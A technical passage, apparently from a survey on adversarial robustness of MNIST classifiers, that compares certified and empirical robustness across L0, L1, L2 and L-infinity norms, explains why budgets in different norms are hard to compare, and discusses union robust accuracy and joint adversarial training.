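Enough pixels must be visible for the network to classify the image reliably, but few enough that most votes include no altered pixels. With 45 visible pixels and 12 altered ones, $\Delta$ is 0.51, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness at the customary L0 budget of 12. This version can certify changes of at most 11 pixels.

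Smaller values of $k$ allow larger certificates in theory, but in practice few digits receive them. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applies the method to changes of 25 pixels. Certified accuracy was highest, at 7.58%, with five visible pixels and fell to zero with 25 visible pixels.

(The median for $k = 5$ is "none" because the classifier gets more than half the digits wrong. Levine and Feizi treat such digits as worse than a certificate of 0 pixels, which means that the unaltered digit is correct but no change has a guarantee.)

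*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) improved on the earlier L0 certificates for MNIST with Box-NN, a much simpler classifier that needs no vote. Its decision regions consist of boxes, each of which specifies a range of values for every pixel. Boxes suit L0 because altering one pixel changes the number of pixels outside a box's ranges by at most one.

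Levine and Feizi also tested their classifier with the Pointwise Attack, on a sample of only 275 digits. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, nearly four times the certified 8. They call this an improvement on the 22 pixels they quote for Binary ABS. But Schott and colleagues' table gives 36.5 pixels for Binary ABS under the same attack, so whether 31 is an improvement depends on which version of the earlier result one uses.

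### The distance between proof and attack

Schott and colleagues also estimated a lower bound for ABS under L2. ABS favours the digit whose generative model can produce the image closest to the input. Let $d_y$ be the distance from the input to the closest image of the correct digit and $d_c$ the distance to the closest image of any other digit. A change of length $\varepsilon$ can increase the first distance by at most $\varepsilon$ and reduce the second by at most $\varepsilon$. Leaving aside a term for how typical the generated image is, the label is safe as long as

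$$\varepsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2}.$$

If the closest images are at distances 2 and 4, for instance, no change shorter than 1 can alter the label.

The lower bound for ABS averaged 0.690 over the test set. The attacks found a median distance of 2.3, more than three times as large, though comparing a mean with a median gives only a rough idea of the gap. Schott and colleagues reported the mean to compare it with an earlier guarantee of 0.48 by Hein and Andriushchenko. Under L-infinity, they give a median guarantee of 0.06, apparently also for ABS, and the attacks found a median distance of 0.23.

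These results show only that the true values lie between the two bounds. Even the lower bound is not strictly proven, because it assumes that the search over generated images found the closest one. The search tries 8,000 random starting points and then follows the gradient from the best. If it missed a closer image of a wrong digit, the real $d_c$ is smaller, and so is the safe distance.

### What a published score must state

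- The norm, the budget and the pixel scale, and whether the attack kept every pixel between black and white.
- How many test digits the evaluation used and which ones, with a margin of error.
- Accuracy on unaltered digits, and whether digits that the classifier already got wrong count as failures in the robust score.
- Every attack, with its steps, step size and restarts, including at least one that needs no gradients. The score must combine them digit by digit.
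- The full accuracy-distortion curve, or the smallest distance found for each digit, so that readers can apply a different budget. If a median appears, how it treats failed attacks.
- For a certified score, the verifier, its time limit per digit and the number of digits left undecided. For a method based on random samples, also the number of samples, the confidence level and the share of abstentions.
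- The number of training runs and the spread between them. If there was only one run, a lead of a few tenths of a point should not count as an improvement.
- Where to download the trained weights, because a later attack may lower the score.

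## Why scores under different norms are hard to compare

Schott and colleagues attacked the same classifiers under L2, L-infinity and L0, and a different classifier scored best under each norm. Part of this variation reflects real differences in robustness, since each norm restricts the attacker differently and a classifier can be strong under one and weak under another. The rest comes from the measurements, because the budgets are conventions, the attacks are better for some norms than for others, and no formula converts a budget in one norm into an equally hard budget in another.

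### Four classifiers, three rankings

Four of the classifiers were an ordinary convolutional network, the Madry model, ABS and Binary ABS. The ten generative models in ABS are variational autoencoders. Each is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. ABS uses the encoders only in training, because an encoder is itself a network that an attacker could fool. To label a new image $x$, ABS searches for the code $z$ with which each decoder $G_c$ reproduces $x$ best. Leaving out a constant, the score for digit $c$ is

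$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2 - K(z)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is fixed and $K(z)$ is a penalty for unusual codes. The digit with the highest score wins. The learned correction in Binary ABS multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06.

The table gives the accuracy that remained after all attacks in each norm, combined digit by digit.

| Classifier | L2, budget 1.5 | L-infinity, budget 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
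|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Madry model | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 39% | 77% | 82% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |

ABS leads under L2, Binary ABS leads narrowly under L0, and the Madry model leads under L-infinity but comes last under another norm, behind even the ordinary network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* points out that ABS is also weak under L-infinity, and Binary ABS under L2. All four classifiers get about 99% of unaltered digits right, so general accuracy does not explain these differences.

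The formula for the score probably explains much of the result for plain ABS. The formula depends on the image only through a squared Euclidean distance, so a change with a small L2 length cannot change the score much. An L-infinity attacker can make changes with a large L2 length. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, and ABS already fails on half the digits at 2.3.

### Two linear classifiers

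A simple linear classifier that tells 3s from 8s can show the same reversal. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers "3" if the total is positive. For a given 3, the total is the margin $m$, which an attacker must lower to zero to reach the decision boundary.

Classifier A uses 4 pixels with a weight of 1 each and has a margin of 2. Classifier B uses 100 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each and has a margin of 2.5. We assume the value of each of these pixels can change by up to 1 in the direction that lowers the total.

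| Norm | Distance for A | Distance for B | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| L0 | 2 pixels | 25 pixels | 12 pixels |

Under L-infinity, the attacker moves every pixel that the classifier uses. Against A, four pixels have to move by 0.5 each. Against B, a hundred pixels each contribute a little, so 0.25 is enough. Under L0, the attacker needs only two full flips against A but 25 against B. A therefore withstands attacks within the L-infinity budget and fails within the other two, while B fails only within the L-infinity budget. (Under L1 the distances are 2 and 25, so B also passes the customary budget of 10 and A does not.)

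A general formula gives these distances. If $w$ is the list of weights, a change $\delta$ alters the total by $w^\top\delta$, and Hölder's inequality limits this to

$$|w^\top\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

For any $w$, some $\delta$ reaches the limit, so the distance to the boundary is exactly

$$d_p = \frac{m}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The norm on the weights is the dual of the norm on the change. The dual of L-infinity is L1, so the L-infinity distance depends on the sum of the absolute weights. L2 is its own dual. The dual of L1 is L-infinity, so the L1 distance depends only on the largest weight. L0 has no dual norm, but the L0 distance is easy to calculate because the attacker flips the pixels with the largest weights until those weights add up to the margin. For a neural network, the formula holds approximately with the gradient in place of the weights. Scionis and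 colleagues use this estimate to choose the starting radius for one of their attacks.

The formula also suggests how training in one norm shapes a classifier. To resist L-infinity changes, a classifier needs a small sum of weights relative to its margin, which tends to favour a few informative pixels, as in A. To resist L1 changes, it must have no single large weight, which favours many pixels with small weights, as in B. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some kinds of data, no classifier can do well at both.

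Dividing the formula for L2 by the formula for L-infinity gives

$$\frac{d_2}{d_\infty} = \frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

This ratio is 2 for A and 10 for B. On MNIST it ranges from 1, for a classifier that uses a single pixel, to 28, for one that gives all 784 pixels equal weight.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) takes the opposite view, that in high dimensions the choice between these two norms changes distances only by a constant factor. The paper estimates the size of a network's decision boundary. Its method calls for L2 distances, but it uses FGSM, an L-infinity attack, because FGSM is faster. The justification is that boundaries near adversarial examples are flat in almost all directions and that the average ratio of the two distances approaches a limit as the number of dimensions grows. For weights drawn at random from a normal distribution,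 there is indeed such a limit. The ratio is close to $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ for $n$ pixels, or about 22 on MNIST. (The paper prints the limit as $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.8, presumably after dividing by $\sqrt n$, since the L2 distance is never smaller than the L-infinity distance.)

Trained classifiers do not have random weights, and the ratio between their L2 and L-infinity distances varies widely. Dividing Schott and colleagues' median L2 distances by their median L-infinity distances gives about 14 for the ordinary network, 10 for ABS, 4 for the Madry model and 3 for Binary ABS. A ratio of medians only approximates the typical ratio for a single digit, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold spread. A constant conversion factor may be good enough for networks trained in the same way, but it fails for classifiers with different defences, which are the ones people want to compare.

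### No exchange rate between budgets

An evaluator might still hope to choose L2 and L-infinity budgets that are equally demanding. The changes allowed by an L-infinity budget of 0.3 form a cube in 784 dimensions, with the original image at its centre. The changes allowed by an L2 budget form a ball. There are several sensible ways to match a ball to the cube, and each gives a different radius:

| Way of matching an L-infinity budget of 0.3 | L2 radius |
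|---|---|
| The largest ball that fits inside the cube | 0.3 |
| The ball with the same volume as the cube | 4.1 |
| The root-mean-square length of uniform noise in the cube | 4.85 |
| The distance from the centre to a corner | 8.4 |

These calculated figures ignore the limits on pixel values at black and white. The largest is 28 times the smallest, and none matches the usual L2 budgets of 1.5 and 2. When budgets are matched by volume, an L2 budget of 1.5 corresponds to an L-infinity budget of only 0.11.

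Several papers have matched volumes. The exact rule, which *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) gives for a cube with an L-infinity radius of 1, is

$$\varepsilon_2 = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\Gamma\Big(\frac d2+1\Big)^{1/d}\varepsilon_\infty,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. On MNIST this multiplies the L-infinity budget by 13.6.

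*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses a simpler rule, $\varepsilon_2=\sqrt{d/\pi}\;\varepsilon_\infty$, and calls it an overapproximation within a constant factor. It turns an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on MNIST into an L2 budget of 1.58, where the exact rule gives 1.36. This radius is 16% larger, which in 784 dimensions multiplies the volume by about 10⁵⁰. The paper's conversion for CIFAR-10, from 2/255 to 36/255, fits the rule only if $d$ is 1,024, the number of pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, and counting all 3,072 of them gives about 63/255.

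*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* also reports that any two MNIST digits are at least 3.24 apart under L2, so its budget of 1.58 is about half that distance. Matching volumes in the same way would turn the customary L-infinity budget of 0.3 into an L2 budget of 4.7, well above 3.24. An L2 ball of that radius could contain other images from the dataset, so volume matching doesn't guarantee a budget that preserves the label.

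The conversion has since become a convention. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), which estimates how robust any classifier could be on a given dataset, used the $\sqrt{d/\pi}$ rule to set its L2 budgets and compared its results with the L2 robustness of Schott and colleagues' classifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) derived its own equal-volume rule. For an L-infinity radius of 1, it got an L2 radius of 21.39 instead of the correct 13.6, because it took the side of the cube to be $\varepsilon_\infty$ instead of $2\varepsilon_\infty$ and multiplied by $\sqrt\pi$ instead of dividing by it.

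Even with the right radius, a ball and a cube of equal volume have almost nothing in common. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the share of volume lying in both tends to zero as the dimension grows. On MNIST, the reason is that uniform noise in the cube has nearly the same length every time, 4.85 with a standard deviation of less than 0.08. Almost none of it is shorter than 4.1, the radius of the ball. A direct calculation puts the shared fraction at about 10⁻²¹. (The paper's own figure for MNIST is more than a hundred orders of magnitude smaller, while *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021), a thesis with the same theorem, has one that is more than ten orders larger.)

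The paper concludes that a complete defence against L-infinity attacks need not offer any protection against L2 attacks. This warning is sound, but the theorem concerns changes drawn at random from the ball, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) examined where successful attacks on undefended networks fall. On MNIST, at the budgets it used, the L2 adversarial examples lay inside the L-infinity cube. None of the L1 examples lay inside the cube, even though most of the L1 ball's volume does, and none of the L-infinity examples lay inside the L1 ball. The volume two regions share can therefore understate or overstate how many attacks fall inside both.

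### Two budgets that looked comparable

Mismatched budgets also appear in recent work on much larger images. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2026) defend a program that looks for manufacturing defects in photographs. They report its AUROC, the probability that the program gives a defective item a higher anomaly score than a sound one. Guessing would score 50%. On one of their three datasets, the defended program scored 97.7% without an attack, 76.2% under an L-infinity attack of 8/255 and 93.6% under an L2 attack of 64/255. They describe the L2 attacker as structurally weaker "at comparable nominal budgets".

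The L-infinity and L2 budgets are far apart for images of this size. Each image has 448 by 448 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 602,112 values. Changing every value by the L-infinity budget of 8/255 gives an L2 length of 24.3, which is 97 times the L2 budget of 0.25. An attacker with that L2 budget could change only about 64 values by 8/255. If the attacker spread the budget evenly over all the values, each would move by about a twelfth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. An L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity cube would need a radius of about 11.8.

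An attacker can concentrate an L2 change on a few pixels, while spreading the change is more useful under L-infinity. Khan and Krawczyk explain their weaker L2 attack by saying that the L2 constraint spreads the change across all pixels, which may describe their attack better than it describes the norm. Their general formula takes steps along the sign of the gradient whatever the norm, and this spreads an L2 change evenly. If they used it for the L2 test, the attack was weaker than the budget allowed. They caution that the better L2 score reflects the threat model and not a special resistance to L2 attacks. With a budget this small, though, the test gives little evidence of how the detector would perform against an L2 attack as disruptive as the L-infinity one.

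### What a guarantee in one norm covers in another

Certified accuracy can carry over from one norm to another, because the norms limit each other. For $1\le p\le q$,

$$\|\delta\|_q \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p \;\le\; d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\|\delta\|_q.$$

Suppose a proof covers every change of L2 length up to 1.5 to an image of a digit. If all 784 pixels move by $\varepsilon$, the L2 length is $28\varepsilon$, so the proof covers L-infinity changes of up to 1.5/28, or about 0.054. It also covers any change to two pixels, since fully flipping both gives a length of 1.41. Changes to three pixels can reach a length of 1.73, so the proof does not cover all of them. The table gives the same calculation for each of the usual budgets.

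| Proven budget | Covers L-infinity up to | Covers L2 up to | Covers L1 up to | Covers L0 up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no pixels |
| L2 1.5 | 0.054 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 pixels |
| L1 10 | 0.013 | 0.36 | 10 | 10 pixels |
| L0 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 pixels |

(An L2 guarantee of 1.5 stretches to 2.25 under L1 because no pixel can change by more than 1. The square of each change is then no larger than the change itself, so the squared L2 length is at most the L1 size.)

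Almost every off-diagonal entry is far below the usual budget for its column. The exception is the L1 guarantee, which covers ten of the twelve pixels in the L0 budget. An L-infinity guarantee of 0.3 does not cover a single flipped pixel. An L0 guarantee covers nothing outside its own norm, because an attacker can change all 784 pixels by a tiny amount.

*Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* found that certifying the L-infinity cube gave no useful L2 guarantee on MNIST, even though the L2 adversarial examples for an undefended network lay inside that cube. A network with the L-infinity certificate would resist those examples, but an attacker could look for others in the part of the L2 ball outside the cube, for instance by changing a single pixel by 0.8.

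Theoretical papers use the same inequalities, and the factors can be easy to overlook. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove their results for L2 changes to each patch of an image, then extend them to every norm with $p\ge2$ by scaling the budget by up to $d^{1/2-1/p}$. They write that all the proofs still hold and only the radius differs. For L-infinity the factor is $\sqrt d$. If a whole MNIST digit were one patch, the factor would be 28, so a theorem that covered L2 changes of up to 1.5 would cover L-infinity changes of up to 0.054, as in the table. They print the inequality behind this step the wrong way round, with the L2 norm as the smaller of the two, but the scaling is correct. They also observe that an L0 budget of one can cause large errors in the worst case. Values in their model have no upper limit, so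 altering one can make the L2 length of the change arbitrarily large, whereas one altered MNIST pixel adds at most 1.

The inequalities are more useful for checking attacks than for extending proofs. An adversarial example found under one norm sets an upper limit on the smallest adversarial distance for that image under every other norm. Schott and colleagues found that changing four pixels was enough to fool the Madry model on half the digits. A four-pixel change has an L2 length of at most 2, so the model's median L2 distance cannot exceed 2. In the L2 curve that Madry and colleagues published, the median is above 5. An evaluator who had the L0 result would have known, without running another attack, that the L2 attack had failed to find the closest adversarial examples.

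### Uneven attacks and customary budgets

Differences between columns can also come from the attacks. Against ABS, Schott and colleagues could run eight L2 attacks, five L-infinity attacks and two L0 attacks, one of which only added random noise. The L0 accuracies are therefore probably the loosest upper bounds. Croce and Hein later lowered the Madry model's L2 accuracy to 12%, despite gradient masking. That would move the model from just behind Binary ABS in Schott and colleagues' L2 column to just ahead of the ordinary network.

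Even current attacks are better developed for some norms than for others. Scionis and colleagues scored combinations of attacks against the best result their whole pool found for each image, with 100% meaning a perfect match. They averaged the scores over 13 photograph classifiers they had not used to choose the combinations.

| Norm | Match with 4,000 passes | Match with 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
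| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| L2 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| L-infinity | 99.3% | 99.6% |

They think L-infinity attacks need less computation because so much earlier research focused on that norm. With the same amount of computation, an L1 score is therefore likely to overstate robustness more than an L-infinity score. Under L0, the shortfall was largest for the two classifiers trained against L0 attacks, which had matches of 91% and 93% at 4,000 passes and 98% each at 12,000. The true shortfalls may be greater, because the pool's best result is only an upper bound.

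Scores also depend on the budget chosen for each norm. If the L-infinity budget were 0.2 instead of 0.3, linear classifier B would pass under every norm and look generally robust. Rankings of real classifiers change with the budget too. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, each of ten classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, moved by at least two places.

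The relative size of the customary L2 and L-infinity budgets varies from one dataset to the next. One way to compare them is to divide the L2 budget by the L2 distance from the center of the L-infinity cube to a corner. This gives 18% on MNIST, with budgets of 1.5 and 0.3. For the budgets that Scionis and colleagues take as references, it gives 29% on CIFAR-10 (0.5 and 8/255) and 49% on ImageNet (3 and 4/255, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels). By this measure, the L2 test is much milder relative to its L-infinity counterpart on MNIST than on ImageNet.

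It is hard to set fair budgets by allowing changes that look equally large to a person, because the norms rank the sizes of changes differently. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a set of lecture slides, compares a digit with a noisy copy of itself and with similar-looking images of other digits, such as a 4 and a 9. Under L0, L1 and L2, the other digits are closer to the original than the noisy copy is. The uniform noise stayed within an L-infinity limit but had a greater L2 norm than most of the changes that turned one digit into another. The slides recommend L-infinity because it stops an attacker from using the whole budget to draw or erase a few strokes. They also say that L0 and L1 do better in other examples and that the main aim is to discourage L2.

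The argument against L2 is convincing for noise, but it doesn't show that L-infinity matches human perception. The human study by Tramèr and colleagues found that people can redraw a good share of digits within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The slides present norm limits as a stopgap, in the hope of a better way to decide which altered images should keep their label.

### Attempts at a common scale

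Comparing median distances avoids choosing a budget, but each median still has the units of its norm, so a median of 1.4 under L2 cannot be directly compared with one of 4 pixels under L0. Dividing each median by that of an undefended network removes the units. The table shows Schott and colleagues' medians, with this ratio in brackets.

| Classifier | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 (1) | 0.08 (1) | 9 (1) |
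| Madry model | 1.4 (1.3) | 0.34 (4.3) | 4 (0.4) |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 (1.2) | 0.44 (5.5) | 36 (4.0) |
| ABS | 2.3 (2.1) | 0.23 (2.9) | 22 (2.4) |

The ranking still changes with the norm. Binary ABS now leads under L-infinity as well as L0, but it is third under L2. The ratios do make each defence easier to understand. Fooling the Madry model takes L-infinity changes four times as large as fooling the ordinary network, L2 changes about a quarter larger, and less than half as many altered pixels. ABS improves on the ordinary network by a factor of two to three under every norm, but its accuracy of 8% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 does not show this.

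However, the ratios depend on the choice of undefended network, as the linear classifiers show. A baseline classifier with 25 pixels of weight 0.2 and a margin of 1 has distances of 0.2 under L-infinity, 1 under L2 and 5 pixels under L0. Compared with it, A is 2.5 times better under L-infinity, no better under L2 and worse under L0. A baseline with 4 pixels of weight 1 and the same margin has distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 pixel, and A is exactly twice as good under every norm. Both baselines are undefended and equally legitimate, but A looks specialized for L-infinity only when compared with the first.

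Scionis and colleagues instead compare each classifier with the best available ones. For each image, they take the largest distance that any classifier in their pool achieves. Together, these distances describe an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each image as the best real classifier for that image. A real classifier's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its accuracy-distortion curve divided by the area under the imaginary classifier's curve. Each area equals a mean distance, so the index is the real classifier's mean distance divided by the imaginary classifier's.

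On CIFAR-10, a different classifier leads in each of the four norms, and each leader's training targeted the norm in which it leads.

| Leader under | Index under L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| L1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| L2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| L-infinity | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |

On MNIST, the classifier that ranks first under L0 ranks third from last under each of the other norms. But on ImageNet, one classifier ranks first under L0, L1 and L2 and third under L-infinity. All ten ImageNet classifiers had been trained against L-infinity attacks, so none was specialized for another norm. How much the rankings disagree therefore depends partly on which classifiers are compared.

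The index has no units, but its percentages mean different things under different norms. The L-infinity leader scores 87.7% and the L0 leader 72.2%, but this does not show that the first resists L-infinity changes better than the second resists L0 changes. Each score is relative to the best of the pool in one norm, so adding a classifier can change it. Suppose classifier P has distances of 1 and 3 on two images, and classifier Q has distances of 2 and 2. The best distances on the two images are 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.5. P and Q each have a mean of 2, so both score 80%. If a new classifier has distances of 4 and 1, the best distances become 4 and 3, and the scores of P and Q fall to 57% although neither has changed. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index is relative to the pool, and they publish a fixed pool so that later scores stay comparable.

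The index also removes the need to choose a budget, but only because it counts all budgets equally, up to the largest distance in the pool. On MNIST, this would reward a classifier for keeping its label at budgets where a person already sees another digit. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the curve as well, since the area does not show whether a classifier is strong against small changes or large ones.

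Human judgement could provide a scale that means the same thing in every norm. For each digit, an evaluator would divide the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer by the size of the smallest change that makes people read a different digit, with both measured in the same norm. A ratio of 1 would mean that the classifier's answer changes at about the same distance as people's. A lower ratio would mean that the classifier is too sensitive, and a higher ratio that it is not sensitive enough to changes that alter what people read.

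The human study allows a rough comparison across two norms, with a typical human threshold of 25 pixels under L0 and between 0.3 and 0.4 under L-infinity. Divided by these thresholds, the Madry model's medians are about 0.2 under L0 and 0.9 to 1.1 under L-infinity. The figures for ABS are 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.8, and those for Binary ABS are 1.4 and 1.1 to 1.5. If these figures are roughly right, Binary ABS is too insensitive under both norms, and having the highest median under each is partly a flaw. But the thresholds are uncertain. The L0 threshold is the median size of the successful changes found by a method that does not find the smallest ones, and the L-infinity range is based on only fifty digits altered by hand. The study did not cover L2, the norm in which ABS has its clearest lead.

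## Testing one classifier against several norms at once

Separate scores for each norm do not show how a classifier would fare against an attacker who can choose a different norm for each image. Union robust accuracy measures this. It is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change that fits within at least one of the budgets. If $S_p$ is the set of permitted changes under one norm, then

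$$\text{RA}_{\text{union}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta\in S_1\cup S_2\cup S_\infty\big].$$

Average robust accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies measured separately under each norm. Tramèr and Boneh define both the average and the union as error rates. They write that the average shows a trade-off between norms most clearly, while the union is the more natural measure for security because an attacker needs only one change that works.

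The two measures can rank classifiers differently. In this invented example, "yes" means classifier C or D gets the image right under every change within the budget.

| Image | C, L-infinity | C, L2 | C, L1 | D, L-infinity | D, L2 | D, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
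| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

C has a higher average accuracy than D, 73% to 60%. But C withstands attacks under all three norms only on image 1, so its union accuracy is 20%, while D's is 60%.

C and D are the two extremes. C fails on different images under each norm, and D always fails on the same ones. In general,

$$\text{RA}_1+\text{RA}_2+\text{RA}_\infty-2\ \le\ \text{RA}_{\text{union}}\ \le\ \min(\text{RA}_1,\text{RA}_2,\text{RA}_\infty),$$

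so nobody can work out a union score from three published accuracies. It takes the results for individual images.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a classifier can fail to resist two norms together for reasons that no training method could fix. They used an artificial task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, which are equally common. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

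$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a mean shifted very slightly towards the label, but together the weak features are informative.

With $d=784$, $\alpha=2$ and $p_0=0.95$, $\eta$ is about 0.07. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. One that uses the sign of the sum of the weak features is right 97.7% of the time, because the sum has a mean of 56 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 28.

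An L-infinity attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.14, can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.07 to −0.07. The sum of the weak features then usually has the wrong sign, and the classifier that relies on it drops to 2.3% accuracy. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.86, so the classifier that uses it is still 95% accurate. A classifier therefore needs the strong feature to resist L-infinity changes.

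A classifier needs the weak features to resist L1 changes. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1, which reduces the strong-feature classifier's accuracy to zero. The same budget changes the sum of the weak features by at most 2 out of 56, and the weak-feature classifier keeps 97.3% accuracy.

By Theorem 1, however a classifier combines the features, its robust error averaged over an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$ and an L1 budget of 2 is at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers +1 achieves 1/2.

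The proof needs only two attacks. The L-infinity attack shifts all the weak features by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label, and the L1 attack reverses the sign of the strong feature. After the L-infinity attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. After the L1 attack, an input with label −1 has exactly the same mixture. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them.

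Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature is typical of +1 and the weak ones of −1, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$a_\infty=\tfrac12(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad a_1=\tfrac12(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-}),$$

which always add up to 1. Stronger attacks can only lower them. The average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50%, and so is the union robust accuracy.

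This result concerns a distribution that Tramèr and Boneh constructed, and it does not show that digits behave the same way. They say that such distributions are much simpler than real data, and only hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics with similar properties. The result also depends on the budgets. If the L1 budget is below 1, the attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, and the strong-feature classifier keeps 95% accuracy under both norms. The argument applies to pairs of dual norms such as L1 and L-infinity, so it does not cover L2.

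If a person can still read a digit correctly after any change allowed by either budget, then a classifier robust to both kinds of change exists, whether or not anyone can train it. The theorem could therefore apply to MNIST only where the budgets are large enough to confuse people too. Poor union scores on the remaining digits need another explanation, such as the training method.

### Joint training on MNIST

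Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks with the Madry architecture at budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. They trained three networks against attacks in a single norm each and two more against attacks in all three norms. The "avg" strategy trains the network on all three altered versions of each digit, while the "max" strategy uses only the version with the highest loss.

Each network was evaluated on 1,000 test images. The gradient attacks were PGD and SLIDE with 100 steps and 40 restarts, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and EAD. Each norm also had one gradient-free attack: the Pointwise Attack for L1, the Boundary Attack for L2 and a later version of it for L-infinity.

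| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| L-infinity only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% | 38.2% |
| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
| All three, avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% | 63.0% |
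| All three, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 63.4% |

Joint training raises union accuracy a great deal, since no network trained in a single norm reaches even 7%. A network that matched each of these specialists in the norm it was trained on, and failed on the same digits each time, would have a union accuracy of 71.8%, the score of the weakest specialist. The best joint network is 19 points below that.

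The network's failures overlap heavily across the norms. If they were independent, a network with accuracies of 71.7%, 62.6% and 56.0% would have a union accuracy of about 25%, not 52.4%. Some digits are evidently easy to defend under any norm, and others are hard to defend under all of them.

Against gradient attacks, the max network looked much better than it was. Each of the five gradient attacks on its own left it with 70% to 76% accuracy. The Boundary Attack alone reduced it to 59.7%, and all attacks together to 52.4%. (Part of the last drop comes from pooling attacks that succeed on different digits, so gradient-free attacks do not account for all of it.)

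The jointly trained networks had learned the same kind of threshold filters as the Madry model, which hide the gradient from L1 and L2 attacks. This made the L1 and L2 attacks used in training too weak for the networks to learn much from them. Training met its objective of a low loss on the altered digits, but partly because the attacks failed to find the changes that would raise the loss most.

Oddly, the network trained only against L2 attacks did not learn this shortcut, although it would have improved accuracy under L2 PGD, the attack used in training. Under that attack, the L2-trained network kept 74.7% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained network kept 78.1%. Against all L2 attacks, the L2-trained network kept 71.8% and the L-infinity-trained network 11.3%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which takes a lot of computation, or extending certified training to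 several norms.

### MAX, AVG and multi steepest descent

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, keeps gradient attacks in training but changes how they combine. They call Tramèr and Boneh's two strategies MAX and AVG. Both run a separate PGD attack for each norm, and no attack can build on what another has found. Their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that can change norm at every step:

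1. Compute the gradient at the current altered digit.
2. From that point, take one L-infinity step, one L2 step and one L1 step, and project each result back to the budget for its own norm. This gives three candidates.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there.
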